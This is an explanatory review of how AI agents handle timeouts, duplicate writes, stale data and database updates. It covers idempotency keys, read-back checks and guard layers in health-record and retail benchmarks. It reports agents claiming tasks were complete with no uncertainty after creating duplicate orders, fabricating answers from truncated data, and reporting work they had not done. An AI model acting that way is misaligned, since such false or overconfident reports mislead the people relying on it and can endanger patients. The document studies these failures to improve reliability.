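In 90% of the main-experiment episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. In one of these episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, posted it again and reported success. The first post then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent sent it. When GPT-6 Astra encountered the same fault, it asked the operator instead of posting again, so it posted only once.

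Agents may create more duplicate orders in real use than in Li's test, because the test instructions included a sentence with the words "exactly once", which few clinicians would add to a request for potassium. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve and from 58% to 71% for writes still in progress.

### A timeline in seconds

This invented example uses LIMBO's 90-second delay and a search index that lags 120 seconds behind the record, as in two of LIMBO's services. The agent sends an order for 30 mEq of potassium, and the request times out 30 seconds later.

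| Second | Check at once, no key | Wait 120 seconds, no key | Resend with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the order | Sends the order | Sends the order with a key |
| 30 | Timeout | Timeout, starts waiting | Timeout |
| 35 | Search finds nothing | Waiting | Resends with the key; the server creates the order |
| 40 | Resends; the server creates an order | Waiting | Done |
| 90 | The first request takes effect: two orders | The first request takes effect: one order, not yet searchable | The first request arrives; the server recognizes the key and ignores it |
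| 150 | | Search finds nothing; resends: two orders | |
| 210 | | The first order becomes searchable | |

Without a key, both agents have now ordered 60 mEq. The agent in the middle column waited the 120 seconds that the documentation said the search might lag, but it counted them from the timeout, when the order wasn't in the record yet. Li found the same mistake in practice. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a write in flight made a duplicate, and nearly all of them had waited out a documented lag in this way.

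### Why checking alone can't be enough

Li proves that even a careful agent cannot solve this problem without more information. Suppose a write has no key and times out at time $t_0$, and searches show a change only after a lag of $\lambda$. There are two possible worlds: in world A, the server never carries out the request, and in world B, it carries it out at $t_0 + \delta$. Suppose also that an agent acts only on what it can observe, and always completes the task in world A within time $T$ of the timeout.

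1. In world A, the order can exist only if the agent sends it again. So the agent resends it at some time $t_r \le t_0 + T$.
2. In world B, the first request becomes visible at $t_0 + \delta + \lambda$. Until then, every search returns the same result as in world A.
3. If $\delta + \lambda > T$, the agent has therefore seen exactly the same things in both worlds when it reaches $t_r$, so it resends the order in world B too.
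4. The first request also takes effect in world B, and the patient has two orders.

In the timeline, $\delta$ is 60 seconds and $\lambda$ is 120, so an agent that resends within 180 seconds of the timeout makes a duplicate. (Li states the result for $\delta > T + \lambda$, which is stricter than the argument needs.)

A better model can't solve this problem, because the two worlds look identical until it is too late. An agent that never resends avoids the duplicate, but in world A the patient then gets no potassium. It helps if the server guarantees that no request takes effect later than some time $\Delta$ after the timeout. The agent can then wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$, search, and trust the result. None of LIMBO's services gave such a guarantee, and Li notes that few real services do.

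### Why reusing a key is enough

The second proof assumes that the server carries out the request for each key at most once, answers repeats with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent puts a key on the first request and resends the same request with that key until the server confirms it.

The write takes effect exactly once. The first request, the resent one and any copy that the network delivers twice all have the same key, so the server carries out only one of them. The agent keeps resending the request until the server confirms the write, so a lost request doesn't mean a lost write. The agent can do this without knowing whether the first request went through.

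Li then tested this by adding an optional key to every write that wasn't already safe to repeat and describing the option in the tool's documentation. Across four models, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% for writes in flight, and from 74% to 7% for writes delivered twice. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, although nobody had told them to.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 resent writes that kept the original key caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of those led to duplicates. Twice the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both attempts created duplicates.

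### How agents choose between keys

A key's description can also make an agent less likely to use it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models one decision at a time. A write to a software project had timed out, and a search had found nothing. The prompt included the original key and an explanation that resending with it was safe. Some prompts also included one line about a second key that offered no protection.

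*RetryBench* judges the decision itself, not just how it turns out. Let $W$ be the set of worlds that fit what the agent can see. A retry $a$ is justified if

$$\text{Protected}(a) \;\lor\; \forall w \in W:\ \text{Ended}(w) \land \text{NoEffect}(w).$$

Retrying an order is safe only if a valid idempotency key protects the retry or it is certain that the first attempt has ended without any effect.

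| Choice | First attempt failed | Still in flight | Took effect, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with another key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave it unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the original order was never placed, resending it with a different key gives the right result, but only by luck. A test that checked only final results would reward the agent for resending in that case.

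GPT-5.6 Luna, one of three GPT-5.6 models in the experiment, used the original key in all 40 decisions when the prompt mentioned no other key. The wording of the extra line made a large difference.

| Description of the extra key | Used the original key | Used the wrong key | Left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
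| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The pattern held for other phrasings. Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the extra line called the second key a possible, potential or proposed "recovery key". It used the original key in 113 of 120 decisions when the line had neutral wording such as "another key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly in all 40 decisions under each of the original descriptions.

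The phrase "recovery key" suggests that the key is meant for recovery, so Luna's choice has some basis, but the prompt also said that different keys don't protect one another. The models ran without extended reasoning and on only four tasks, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital. Presentation also affected the models' choices in a second experiment, which offered no key. Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first action listed.

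An agent in a health record could easily see several keys, for example in a log of earlier orders. The harness can create, store and attach the key itself, so that the model never has to choose one.

### Keys on a health record server

Some health data services already accept idempotency keys. Health Gorilla's *Idempotent Requests* describes a header for POST requests, `HG-Idempotency-Key`. If a request repeats an earlier key and payload, the server returns the original reply. If it is still processing the first request, it returns `202 Accepted`, so the agent knows the order is pending. If the key is the same but the payload has changed, it returns `409 Conflict`.

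The last rule matters for agents because they often word the same order slightly differently each time, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found in their reruns. If an agent rewords its order after a timeout and reuses the key, the server will reject it. The agent may then choose a new key, which removes the protection against duplicates. Health Gorilla recommends storing the key with the original request. The harness should also store the payload and resend it unchanged.

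The server has to record the key and carry out the write as a single step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive together, it could check both before recording the key and place the order twice. Amazon Web Services' guidance *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* recommends locks or transactions for this. It also recommends deleting old keys regularly. A key therefore prevents duplicates only for a limited time, and an agent that resumes a task the next day shouldn't rely on the previous day's key.

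Where a FHIR server has no such header, an identifier can do much the same job. The harness gives the order its own identifier before the first attempt and sends it with a conditional create:

`If-None-Exist: identifier=https://hospital.example/agent-orders|7f3a`

The payload must contain the same identifier. If the first request arrives after the second, the server finds the order that the second request created and ignores the first. This also works on Google Cloud's servers, but it is fully safe only on a server that searches and creates in one step.

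Some servers also let the client choose a new record's address, so the agent can send a PUT to `MedicationRequest/agent-7f3a`. Sending the same request twice still leaves one order. But if a nurse stops the order before the second request arrives, that request could make it active again. HL7 defines a header for this, `If-None-Match: *`, which tells the server to write the record only if it doesn't exist yet.

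None of these methods detects an order that a physician has already placed for the same drug. A key shows only that two requests are copies, so the agent still has to search for equivalent orders before its first attempt.

### Checking before each retry

Many services don't accept keys, but software can at least check the record before it resends a request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents a wrapper around an agent's tools that does this. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended change is in the record. If it is, the wrapper reports success. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. It resends the request only if the change is missing, using the same key where the service accepts one.

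The experiment consisted of 300 episodes in which a Gemini Flash-Lite model did one of two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account or recording an invoice. When faults were most frequent, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the prompt for the agent without the wrapper told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Few developers would write such a prompt, although many software libraries retry this way.

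A smaller experiment compared three versions on the customer task.

| Version | Task completed | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the change is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

The version that never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper. Each retry is another chance for a fault, and a check made too early can wrongly report that the change is missing. The test used only one model and one task, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance.

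Such wrappers add little for frontier models, because these models already check. Li tested a similar layer, and it made one model, GPT-6 Sol, perform worse. Without the layer, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 12% of episodes where a write was still being processed. When told that the layer would check before any identical retry, it asked in only 3%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The layer's check was no better than the model's own at detecting unfinished writes.

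Agents placed fewer duplicate orders when they had no way to search for existing ones. Frontier models created duplicates in 13% of episodes with no search, 28% where the search was up to date, and 31% where its results lagged behind. Agents that couldn't search usually asked the operator, while those that could search trusted an empty result.

Automatic retries without a check are clearly harmful. When Li's harness retried failed requests before the model saw the error, as many libraries do by default, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In a clinical test by Zhan and colleagues, ordinary retries produced 51 duplicates in 60 runs of one model, compared with 5 without retries. A harness can safely repeat a read, but it should turn off automatic retries for any POST that has no key.

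### Waiting, using a key or asking a person

Li also compared two methods for handling writes still in flight, waiting and using keys. In the waiting versions, the harness held back a repeated write for a set time plus the search lag, then checked the record.

| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Minutes per episode, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
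| Agent decides, no added keys | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, agent attaches them | 91% | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys on every write, harness attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 |

If the server accepts keys, the agent should resend the order with its key at once. It gains nothing by waiting.

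Waiting works well if the hospital knows the longest a request can stay in flight and that time is short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked better than using keys, because the agents sometimes misused the keys. With long and variable delays, even waiting an hour wasn't enough in a sixth of the episodes. The variable delays were Li's own assumption, so a hospital would have to measure the delays on its own server.

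If the agent has neither a key nor a known limit, whether it should resend depends on which would do more harm, a duplicate order or a missing one. A second order for a routine blood test means one extra blood draw, and the laboratory may notice the duplicate, so it is reasonable for the agent to search once and resend if it finds nothing. A second potassium order could be dangerous, so the agent should hand over to a person, and do so immediately if the patient urgently needs the drug. Agents don't seem to make this distinction. In LIMBO, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be chance.

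The person the agent asks about a missing order needs information the agent lacks. LIMBO's operator could see what had happened to each write that returned an error, and replied after 15 simulated minutes. A nurse who opens the same chart sees the same list without the order, so finding out what happened may take a call to the pharmacy or someone with access to the server's queue. The agent can help by sending a precise message: "I sent an order for 30 mEq of oral potassium for patient S6474456 at 10:15 and got no confirmation. A search at 10:16 did not find it, but it may still appear. I have not sent it again."

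## Confirming that data are complete and a write took effect

Unlike a timeout, which signals that something may have gone wrong, some faults come with an ordinary success message. A search may return yesterday's potassium level when the laboratory has a newer one, or a server may acknowledge an order but never save it. The agent or its harness can catch many of these faults by checking replies against the record, but the check can also go wrong.

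### Replies that look successful

Any of these faults could lead to a wrong decision about potassium without a single error message.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A level of 3.2 from yesterday | This morning's level is 4.1 |
| Missing page | 100 drug orders, none for potassium | The potassium order is on the next page |
| Another patient's data | A level of 2.9 | The result belongs to someone else |
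| Conflicting sources | A preliminary level of 3.2 | The final result for the same sample is 3.8 |
| Unsaved write | A message that the server created the order | The record contains no new order |

Agents often accept such replies. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that used real files, small databases and a local web server, and planted a fault in one of the tool calls. They sorted 2,100 runs by whether the agent gave the right answer, admitted it had none, or fabricated, meaning that it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

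| Fault | Correct | Admitted failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated but plausible data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one run, the agent received half of the sales records, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the data were truncated or corrupted, agents repeated the call more than once in only 9% of runs. When the researchers kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned, agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and in 16.0% of runs with a notice that the data were unavailable.

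Better models fabricate less often, but they still do it. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all its runs, but in 27.2% of the runs with truncated data.

### Checking what a search returned

Software can check a search result before the agent reads it. Zhan and colleagues call their protective layer MedGuard, and it sits between the agent and the tools. When the agent searches for a potassium level, MedGuard does the following:

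1. It fetches the results from the source that the documentation names as authoritative.
2. It collects any further pages.
3. It removes Observations with the wrong patient or code.
4. It keeps only results with the status "final", "amended" or "corrected".
5. It returns them in the order and number that the agent requested.

The guard has to apply the limit on the number of results last. If the agent asks for one result and the newest is preliminary, applying the limit first would leave the guard with nothing to return.

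In the example of conflicting sources, the guard would discard the preliminary 3.2 and return the final 3.8, so the patient would need no potassium. But the same rule would also discard a preliminary level of 2.4 that had no final result yet, and a clinician would probably want to see it. Showing such a result with a clear label seems better than dropping it.

When two systems have conflicting final results, their status doesn't show which one to use, so the hospital needs a rule about which system takes precedence. Zhan and colleagues' test environment has one authoritative source, and they acknowledge that not every real EHR does.

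These checks also can't correct a faulty query. If the agent fails to limit a magnesium search to the last 24 hours, MedGuard may return a three-day-old value that passes every check.

### Reading back a write

After a write, the agent can check the record with a read-back. For an order of 30 mEq of potassium, the procedure is:

1. List the patient's equivalent potassium orders and note their identifiers. Call this set $B$.
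2. Send the new order.
3. Run the same search again. Call the new set $A$.
4. Find the orders that are in $A$ but not in $B$: $N = A \setminus B$.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One order in $N$ | The server carried out the request | Accept the order and don't resend it |
| None | The request failed | Resend it once, then check again |
| Two or more | There is a duplicate, or someone else ordered potassium too | Stop and report all of them |
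| The search failed | Unknown | Report that the outcome is uncertain |

Without the list of orders from before the write, the agent couldn't tell its own order from an identical one a physician had placed an hour earlier.

MedGuard follows much the same rules, but only after an unclear reply, so it would miss an order that the server acknowledged but never saved. For a drug such as potassium, it makes sense to read the order back after a success message too. This takes only one request, because the reply to a successful POST gives the new record's address.

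The comparison has to cover the content of the order. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that checking only whether a record exists will miss a write that the server partly completed. Their check for an invoice also requires the right invoice number and amount. For the potassium order, it would cover the patient, drug, dose, unit, route and status. Someone has to define these conditions for every kind of write, and they can be too strict or too loose. If the server stores "oral" as "by mouth" and the software treats that as a different order, it will find no match and send a duplicate.

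Stopping an order doesn't create a new record, so the agent has to reread the one it changed. In the heparin example, it would check that order 847 now has the status `stopped` and still contains its dose.

Agents often skip such checks unless software enforces them. In *Soteria* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash did office-type tasks under rules such as looking at existing files before writing and rereading each file afterwards. It broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks. When software enforced the rules, it broke none and made 62 writes instead of 281, with about as many reads. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and Zwer, 2026) reports a related problem in simulated airline customer service. In 8–17% of the runs in which agents made changes, the agent produced the correct final record without gathering the information it needed to justify the changes.

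### Caches and slow indexes

When an agent repeats a search to confirm a write, some servers return a stored copy of the first result. PSI's developer notes give the example of an application that searches for a patient by phone number, finds nobody, creates the patient and repeats the search. The server returns the earlier empty result, even though the patient now exists.

HAPI FHIR, an open-source FHIR server, reuses search results for one minute by default, according to a developer's reply in Bergamim (2021), *Delay in data visibility*. eHealth DK's *General Aspects of Interacting with Services* describes the same one-minute delay in Denmark's national eHealth system, which also stores the pages of a search result for an hour. But Oracle's *Search Query and Result Caching* describes a server that, by default, never reuses an old result.

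An agent can request a fresh result by adding the header `Cache-Control: no-cache`. The similar value `no-store` may make the results incomplete. In Peña (2025), *Slot search returning outdated status values*, a developer found that the server left out linked records requested in the search with `no-store`, but returned them with `no-cache` alone.

Fresh searches can miss new records too. Google Cloud's FHIR service updates its search index slightly after each write, so a new order may not appear at once. Google's reference page for its *SearchRequest* class gives one exception. The service indexes record identifiers immediately, so an agent that gave its order an identifier can find it without delay:

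`GET MedicationRequest?identifier=https://hospital.example/agent-orders|7f3a`

Adding `patient=S6474456` as a precaution would switch the search back to the slower index, so the agent should search by identifier alone and then check the patient in the result.

None of this helps while the write itself is still in flight, the case for which Li proved that checking can't be enough.

### MedToolFault

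Zhan and colleagues tested MedGuard with MedToolFault, a benchmark they released in November 2026. It adds faults to MedAgentBench's tasks and, unlike MedAgentBench, carries out the agent's writes, so a program can inspect the record afterwards. Of the 255 test tasks, 60 require a write. The nine configurations are small open models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B appears twice, with its reasoning mode on and off.

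The faults fall into six classes. Each configuration faced 806 of them under each method.

| Fault class | What happens | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed interface | The server rejects the search parameter `patient`, and its documentation now lists `subject` | 152 |
| Temporary error | The server returns a 503 error | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete data | The search returns an outdated Observation | 71 |
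| Wrong patient | The search returns another patient's records | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result from a cache contradicts the authoritative record | 104 |
| Ambiguous write, carried out | The server saves the write, then reports an unknown outcome | 60 |
| Ambiguous write, not carried out | The server gives the same reply but saves nothing | 60 |

The researchers assigned the faults in advance and counted every run, even if the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

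A run is a *safe success* if the agent's answer is correct ($A$), the record contains every required change ($S$), and the agent made no forbidden change ($U$):

$$Y = \mathbf{1}[A \wedge S \wedge \neg U].$$

Forbidden changes put the record in an *unsafe state*. They include duplicates, unnecessary orders, orders with the wrong content, and writes to another patient's record. If the agent omits a required order, the run fails but the state isn't unsafe. These rules concern records, and no clinician assessed whether patients would be harmed.

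Without MedGuard, agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults on tasks they had solved without faults. On these tasks, MedGuard raised safe success in every configuration, by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. The first three columns of figures below cover all tasks. The last column covers only the tasks the agent could solve without faults, and weights each task equally.

| Configuration | No faults | Faults | Faults, with guard | Gain on solvable tasks (points) |
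|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 52.9% | 22.8% | 43.4% | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 41.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 |
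| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 |

In five configurations, agents with the guard did slightly better under faults than agents without it did under normal conditions, so the guard may also correct some ordinary mistakes. However, the mix of tasks differs between the columns. Llama's gain is based on only 34 solvable tasks.

The guard also prevented duplicates. In the 60 runs where the server had saved the write but reported an unknown outcome, Qwen3-8B with reasoning made none with MedGuard, compared with 51 with ordinary retries and five without protection. No other configuration made a duplicate with the guard either. This means little for Llama and Phi, because they made none without the guard and often failed to complete the task.

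### Telling the agent to check

An instruction to verify results would be easier to add than a guard. Zhan and colleagues compared the two in a follow-up with four models, including the larger GPT-OSS-20B. One version of the agent received a checklist for verifying patients, data and writes. Another received the raw evidence, such as the lists of records before and after a write, but had to interpret it without help. These are the rates of safe success under faults for three of the models.

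| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 53.8% | 49.0% | 70.0% |
| Checklist | 51.2% | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| Raw evidence | 56.7% | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| MedGuard | 71.8% | 79.4% | 92.2% |

The checklist helped only Ministral. For three of the four models, the guard did much better than either alternative, but for the fourth, Llama, the difference between guard and checklist could be chance. Extra tool calls don't fully explain the guard's advantage, because it still led unprotected agents by 14 to 21 points for the same three models when every version was limited to 12 calls. Removing the read checks lowered these models' success by 7 to 16 points, and removing the write checks lowered it by 5 to 7. Removing the automatic retries and interface repairs had no clear effect.

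The guard's advantage was smaller on questions that only required reading. Across 500 faulted runs with questions from *FHIR-AgentBench*, GPT-OSS answered 133 correctly without protection, 175 with the checklist and 187 with the guard. For all four models, the guard's lead over the checklist could be due to chance.

A general instruction never to invent a value doesn't reliably prevent fabrication when data are incomplete, because an agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think it is inventing anything. When Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents this instruction, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but stayed at about 40% for truncated data.

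Advice can make an agent give up too early. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file an issue and a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while some of their requests failed. If an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it received either a list of those steps with advice or a neutral reminder that it could take another turn. GPT-4o mini's completion rate was 8.3 percentage points lower with the advice than with the reminder. In all 20 cases where only the advised agent failed, the server had temporarily limited its requests. The agent made no further tool calls and reported the task as incomplete. The advice included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have caused this, though Gupta's follow-up couldn't isolate that sentence's effect.

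The two other models in that comparison showed no clear effect. In a later experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every recoverable task whose outcome was known, with or without advice. Zhan and colleagues did not test models this capable, so their results probably overstate how much a frontier agent would gain from MedGuard.

### Where the guard fails

MedGuard relies on a saved write being visible at once and on nobody else changing the record. In one test, the researchers hid a saved write from the next check, as a cache or slow index might. All four guarded models failed all 60 runs. Under its rules, the guard finds no new order in this situation and sends the order again.

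In another test, a second program wrote an equivalent record during the task. GPT-OSS succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with the guard, compared with 3 without it. If exactly one new potassium order appears, the guard accepts it as the agent's, even if it came from a physician and the agent's request failed. If both orders appear, the guard can't distinguish them. An identifier on the agent's order would resolve both cases.

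The design of the experiment may also have favoured the guard. MedGuard runs its own searches first, and one of them can use up a temporary error before the agent's request reaches the server. When the researchers aimed the error at the agent's own request, the guard lowered GPT-OSS's success by 2.8 points. Almost a third of the 806 runs in the main test involve temporary errors, so part of the gain there may come from the guard's searches using up those errors.

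The guard also did not always make the record safer. These are the numbers of unsafe states in the 202 faulted runs that required a write.

| Configuration | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 22 | 71 |

Unsafe states also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, which had the largest gain in safe success. This is probably because the guard helps more writes reach the record, including wrong ones. It can confirm that the server saved an order for 300 mEq of potassium, but it can't detect that the dose should have been 30 mEq.

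In a further set of tasks, agents had to apply rules to data from an outside source. With the guard, Qwen3.5-9B's successes fell from 481 to 297 of 732 under faults, and from 125 to 69 of 138 without faults. When the model sent an invalid search, the server's error named the faulty parameter, but the guard replaced it with a general statement that verification had failed. The agent then repeated the invalid request and never made the required write.

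Zhan and colleagues found this pattern in every run that the guard had turned from success into failure. They haven't tested a version that keeps the original error, but the change seems sensible because the guard can withhold unverified data and still pass on the server's explanation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models and found that the same error text could lead an agent to retry, correct its call or stop, depending on where the text appeared in the conversation. Llama models often stopped when the failed call was no longer in their history.

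### Preventing harm and completing the task

Zhan and colleagues report unsafe states separately from safe success because a guard that blocked every write would never leave the record in an unsafe state, but would also prevent every patient from getting potassium. In their additional tasks, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions.

| Model and tasks | Change in safe success with guard | Unsafe states, without and with guard |
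|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, outside data | from 519 to 726 of 732 | 62 and 0 of 435 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, outside data | from 481 to 297 of 732 | 12 and 0 of 435 |
| Ministral-3-8B, changed conditions | up by 22.9 points | 172 and 307 of 504 |

Evaluating the guard requires both unsafe states and safe success. With the guard, Qwen3.5 had no unsafe states but completed far fewer tasks. Ministral achieved safe success more often, but its unsafe states rose by almost 80%. Its gain in safe success didn't come from carrying out required actions more reliably.

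Some guards prevent harm with little effect on how many tasks an agent completes. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways to stop an agent from changing records before it has completed a verification step. One intercepts any early write and prompts the agent to verify first. With this guard, none of the agent's 467 writes came too early, compared with 4.3% without a guard, and the agent completed 49% of the tasks, compared with 46%. The other guard moves the agent through fixed phases. With it, 4.4% of the agent's writes still came before verification, and the agent completed only 20% of the tasks.

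It also matters which changes to the record a guard checks for. Suppose an agent reads a potassium level of 3.2 and prepares an order for potassium, but a nurse adds a note to the chart before the agent sends it. A guard that blocks the order after any change to the record would delay treatment needlessly. But if a physician has ordered potassium in the meantime, the guard should block the agent's order.

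*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on a PostgreSQL database with 16 kinds of technical operation, such as restarting a job or revoking access. Another program changed the data between the agent's read and its write, and only some of the changes were harmless.

| The guard blocks a write if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Writes completed safely |
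|---|---|---|
| Anything in the database has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions that make the write safe no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe write in the main test. Without a guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe when the other program acted in the gap. The second guard needs a version number to detect a change, and the harness should record that number itself. When the models supplied the number instead, they sometimes gave a wrong one that happened to match the new version, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

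Checking the safety conditions gave the best result, but only for conditions that someone had written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their list didn't cover, and the guard missed all five. A guard whose list covered only the latest potassium level and the active orders would still let a potassium order through if a new test had just shown that the patient's kidneys were failing.

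## Changing business databases without damaging other records

Business systems have many conditions like the ones Zheng and colleagues' guard checked. A shop's software may accept an exchange only for a delivered order, and a factory's may link each purchase of parts to the customer order it is for. An agent can therefore make exactly the change a user asked for and still break a rule about another record.

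Agents make most of the same errors in business systems as in health records. They miss deadlines, order things nobody needs, leave out part of a request and report work they haven't done. They also make writes that block later writes, break links between records and change records outside the request. Hospitals have these last three problems too, but the medical tests rarely show them. MedAgentBench, for example, saves no writes, so one order can't affect the next.

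### Status, links and row limits

Many writes are valid only while a record has a certain status. A shop can cancel a pending order but not one that has shipped. These writes often change the status too, and the new status determines what the agent can do next.

Records also depend on one another. If an agent replaces a production order, the purchase orders for its parts must point to the new one. Databases partly enforce these links with foreign keys, columns whose values must match the key of a row in another table. If someone tries to delete a row that others refer to, the database refuses or, under a setting called `CASCADE`, deletes the other rows as well. But a foreign key doesn't help if the agent cancels a record instead of deleting it, because the row still exists and the links to it remain valid.

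The third rule is that the agent should change only the rows the request covers. This is harder in SQL than in FHIR, where an update normally names one record.

### An update that matches too many rows

In this invented example, customer 17 asks a shop to cancel her desk lamp and her office chair. The `orders` table has four rows.

| order_id | customer_id | item | status | Part of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
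| 301 | 17 | desk lamp | pending | Yes |
| 302 | 17 | office chair | pending | Yes |
| 303 | 52 | office chair | pending | No |
| 304 | 60 | office chair | delivered | No |

The agent writes this update:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE customer_id = 17
  AND item = 'desk lamp' OR item = 'office chair';
```

SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so the condition matches customer 17's desk lamp and every customer's office chairs. The update cancels all four orders. If the agent then checks customer 17's orders, it finds the result she asked for, because the wrongly cancelled orders belong to other customers and it has no reason to check those.

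A transaction gives the agent a chance to notice:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE customer_id = 17
  AND item = 'desk lamp' OR item = 'office chair'
RETURNING order_id, customer_id, item;
-- UPDATE 4

ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL reports how many rows the update changed, and `RETURNING` lists them. The customer asked for two cancellations, so a count of four means the update changed too many orders, and the rollback restores all four. Without `BEGIN`, PostgreSQL would by default commit the update as soon as it finished, and the count would appear too late for a rollback.

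The corrected update names the rows by key and includes the status rule:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE order_id IN (301, 302)
  AND customer_id = 17
  AND status = 'pending'
RETURNING order_id, customer_id, item;
-- UPDATE 2

COMMIT;
```

If the warehouse ships the lamp just before this update runs, the count is 1. The agent can then roll back and ask the customer what to do about the chair.

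The expected row count has to come from the request or from rows the agent has read. If the agent first counts the rows with the same faulty condition, it gets the same wrong number both times and sees no conflict. The count the database reports also leaves out rows that `CASCADE` deletes, so deleting one customer can give a count of 1 even if 40 orders are deleted too.

The check is safer when the harness does it. The agent lists the keys of the rows it means to change. The harness then runs the update, compares the keys of the rows that changed with the list, and commits the update only if they match and otherwise rolls it back. Software does this in milliseconds, which matters because other programs can't change those rows until the transaction ends. A rollback can't undo anything outside the database, such as a cancellation email.

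Permissions can limit the damage even if the agent writes a bad condition. PostgreSQL's row-level security restricts which rows an account can see or change. If the shop had limited the agent's session to customer 17's rows, the faulty update would have cancelled only orders 301 and 302. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in project workspaces, similarly concludes that besides refusing unsafe requests, agents need to choose operations with the least privilege and preserve existing data.

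### When an accepted change blocks the next one

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a family of benchmarks in which agents work in customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent changes a simulated company's database under a written policy.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a retail task in which a customer wants to return a hose and a backpack and exchange the hiking boots from the same order for a waterproof pair. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers the exchange. The return and the exchange both require the order's status to be "delivered", and each changes that status once the shop accepts it. The agent cannot change it back, so only one can succeed.

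| | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First write | Return accepted | Exchange accepted |
| New status | Return requested | Exchange requested |
| Second write | Exchange rejected | Return rejected |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

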